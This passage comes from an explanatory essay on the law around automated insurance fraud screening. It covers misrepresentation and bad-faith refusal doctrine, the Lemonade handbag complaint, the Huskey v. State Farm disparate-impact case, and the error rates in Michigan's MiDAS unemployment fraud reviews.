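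To refuse a claim for misrepresentation, the insurer usually has to prove that the customer made a false statement, that it was material, and that she knew it was false. A typical home policy removes cover if the customer intentionally conceals or misrepresents a material fact. Software can be very good at finding false statements, for example by detecting that a customer's photograph of a "stolen" watch also appears on a shopping website. A statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable insurer handling the claim. It is hardest to prove that the customer knew the statement was false, because people forget, copy the wrong line and trust whoever filled in the form.

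An investigator therefore has to give the customer a chance to explain. Most home policies require a customer to answer questions under oath if the insurer asks. A transcript of the investigator showing her the photograph, hearing her answer and then checking it is much better evidence than a score. The transcript can also clear her. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it had no examples of reviews that cleared someone.

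Different rules apply to false statements on an application. Many states let an insurer cancel a policy from the start over a material misstatement, even an innocent one, though life insurers can generally do this only in the first two years. The insurer has to show that the truth would have changed its decision, so the underwriting guideline becomes evidence again. New York courts expect documents, such as an underwriting manual, that show how the insurer treats similar applicants, and they do not accept an underwriter's unsupported statement that she would have refused. An insurer that replaced its manual with a model would have to prove the same thing by running the version of the model it used at the time on the correct answers.

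### A reasonable basis for refusing

An insurer that refuses to pay a claim because of fraud has to prove the fraud. In many states, a customer seeking damages for bad faith has to prove that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing, and often that it knew this or recklessly ignored it. An insurer that fails to convince a jury that the customer lied may therefore still owe only the policy benefits.

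A high fraud score alone should rarely count as a reasonable basis for refusing a claim, though it is a reasonable basis for asking questions. Suppose the log shows a score of 91 on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, with no call to the customer in between. The insurer can explain why it was suspicious, but it can't show that it investigated. If the investigator instead phoned the customer, heard that she had bought the watch she was claiming for second-hand, and found that the seller had no record of her, the refusal is defensible even if the seller's records later turn out to be incomplete.

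Delay can also be unreasonable. An insurer that leaves a roof claim with its fraud unit for six months without doing anything has not refused the claim, but the customer's roof is still leaking. The record should therefore show what the investigators did during that time.

### Three handbags, claimed twice

In a 2026 complaint, two people who live together allege that the insurer Lemonade wrongly refused to pay after a burglary in 2025. According to the National Law Review, Lemonade had covered their losses from a 2024 burglary at a different home, including three designer handbags. Their 2025 claims listed more than 90 items, including the same three handbags. Lemonade decided that one of them had materially misrepresented her claim by reusing old documents, and it declared cover void under both policies. They say that they mixed up their receipts, that Lemonade gave them no chance to correct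 the mistake, and that it blamed one of them for what the other did.

The complaint does not allege that AI made the decision, although Lemonade automates about 55% of its claims. The case is useful mainly because a program could easily have found the problem. It could have matched receipts across the two claims in seconds and shown that part of the second claim was wrong. Whether the error was material is arguable, since it concerned three of more than 90 items, but an insurer has good reason to care about items it has already paid for. The match would not show whether the customer knew about the error.

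Lemonade's position has some merit, because customers would have little to lose by claiming a duplicate item if they could always withdraw it once the insurer noticed. But the insurer can ask for an explanation without accepting it. It could ask when she last saw the handbags and whether she replaced them after 2024, then check her answers against photographs and card statements. Poor answers would give it evidence of intent, which the receipts don't provide.

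### *Huskey v. State Farm*: when extra human attention is the harm

In the main American lawsuit over fraud screening, Huskey and Wynn (2023, *First Amended Class Action Complaint*) allege that State Farm uses software to separate simple home claims, which it pays quickly, from "high touch" claims that might be fraudulent or complex. They say the software sends Black homeowners' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white homeowners' claims. Their evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

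| | White customers | Black customers | Odds of so large a gap by chance, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for more paperwork | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

Riian Wynn can also compare her claim with an unusually similar one. A storm in March 2022 tore the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it, and she and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, claimed on the same day. She alleges that her claim took about three months longer and needed dozens more contacts with staff, and that she received less cover.

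State Farm could not answer this complaint by proving that a person handled every claim, because the plaintiffs object to the extra handling. An adjuster who asks Wynn for another estimate may be acting sensibly on the file in front of him, but the plaintiffs allege that the software was more likely to send him a file if the customer was Black.

They also argue that fraud software can confirm its own bias. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, and 20 in each group are fraudulent. If the insurer investigates 50 claims from one group and 100 from the other, chosen at random, it will find about one fraud in the first group and two in the second. A model trained on those results would learn that the second group commits twice as much fraud, although the true rates are equal.

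State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, but Kendall (2023), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, let one claim continue under section 3604(b) of the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. She reasoned that home insurance is such a service, partly because lenders require it, and that it remains one after the buyer moves in. She dismissed a claim that State Farm had made homes "unavailable" because neither plaintiff had adequately alleged that its delays forced her out of her home, and a claim under a section on housing finance because a binding precedent excludes insurers from it. She also dismissed Jacqueline Huskey's request for an order to change State Farm's practices because Huskey was no longer a customer.

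A disparate impact claim needs a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. Kendall found all three plausible, given the survey, the alleged decision to automate claims processing, and the allegations about how such algorithms become biased. State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for anything except race, but she answered that plaintiffs need only a plausible disparity at this stage. The objection will matter more later in the case, because differences in the type of damage or the age of the house could explain part of the gap.

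The proposed class has a similar weakness. It includes Black customers who had to send extra paperwork, had three or more contacts with staff or waited more than a month. Of the 151 Black customers in the survey, 134 would qualify. But about 61% of the white customers also did not get paid within a month, so meeting the definition does not show that software flagged a customer's claim. State Farm's own claims data would be far better evidence than the survey or the definition.

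State Farm also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which protects state insurance law from general federal statutes. Kendall rejected the argument at that stage because Illinois law also bans racial discrimination by insurers, so the federal and state laws did not conflict. The argument could be stronger against a lawsuit over prices. In *PCI v HUD*, a separate case about federal housing rules, Pallmeyer (2024) distinguished pricing, which depends on classifying risk, from marketing, claims processing and payment, which involve no actuarial decisions. An insurer can defend a higher premium by pointing to expected losses, but it is harder to see how they would justify asking one neighbour for more paperwork than another.

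Such cases may become less predictable because HUD, the federal housing department, proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact rule. The 2013 version of that rule has three steps, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026). The plaintiff proves a discriminatory effect, the defendant proves that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that need. The removal was still a proposal in late April, according to Lehman's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026). Even without the rule, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act would stand, and Kendall took her three elements from that decision.

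The case has moved slowly since 2023. In February 2024, a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to the tools that sort suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, leaving class-wide claims data for a second phase. He wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. A model inventory like the one the NAIC's Exhibit A requests should have settled whether they existed within a day. In January 2025, the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' motion to compel discovery. The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, and the court has not certified a class or decided whether any tool is biased.

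### Michigan's MiDAS: what happened when investigators joined in

Michigan's unemployment agency has published error rates for fraud findings with and without human involvement, which no private insurer has done. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits, often with no person involved.

Northern Express reports that a woman named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks, declared half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Her figures were inaccurate, but MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without anyone having asked her to explain it. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

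Two error rates are widely cited for MiDAS, 93% for findings made by computer alone and 44% for findings with some human handling. Both are genuine but come from different reviews.

| Review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early partial review, December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
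| Final review, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Congressman Sander Levin, who had pressed the state for the review, made the 93% figure public, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and Associated Press (2017). The last two rows come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The fair comparison is therefore 85% with 44%. By May 2017 the state had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, out of a group of about 28,000, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This interim figure was close to the final one.

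According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could detect a wrong statement, but it had no good way to tell whether the claimant knew it was wrong. The agency was also reviewing its own findings under heavy political pressure, which may have made it generous to claimants in doubtful cases.

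The final review covered only people who had not appealed. Across both groups, the state reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. If the agency had assumed that the findings nobody appealed were correct, it would have been wrong in most cases.

The lower rate for cases that went to an investigator may not be due to the investigator's review, because the state did not explain how it chose cases to refer and may have referred the ones with stronger evidence. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as ones that later "included involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant", yet the agency still reversed nearly half of those it counted in August.

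The review's more serious gap is that it covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose the computer was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it referred. To bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%, investigators would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people while keeping all 15 correct findings, which would be excellent work. If they cleared nobody, the whole difference between 85% and 44% came from which cases they received. An insurer that reports a low error rate among the claims its fraud unit refused should therefore also report how many flagged customers the unit cleared and paid.
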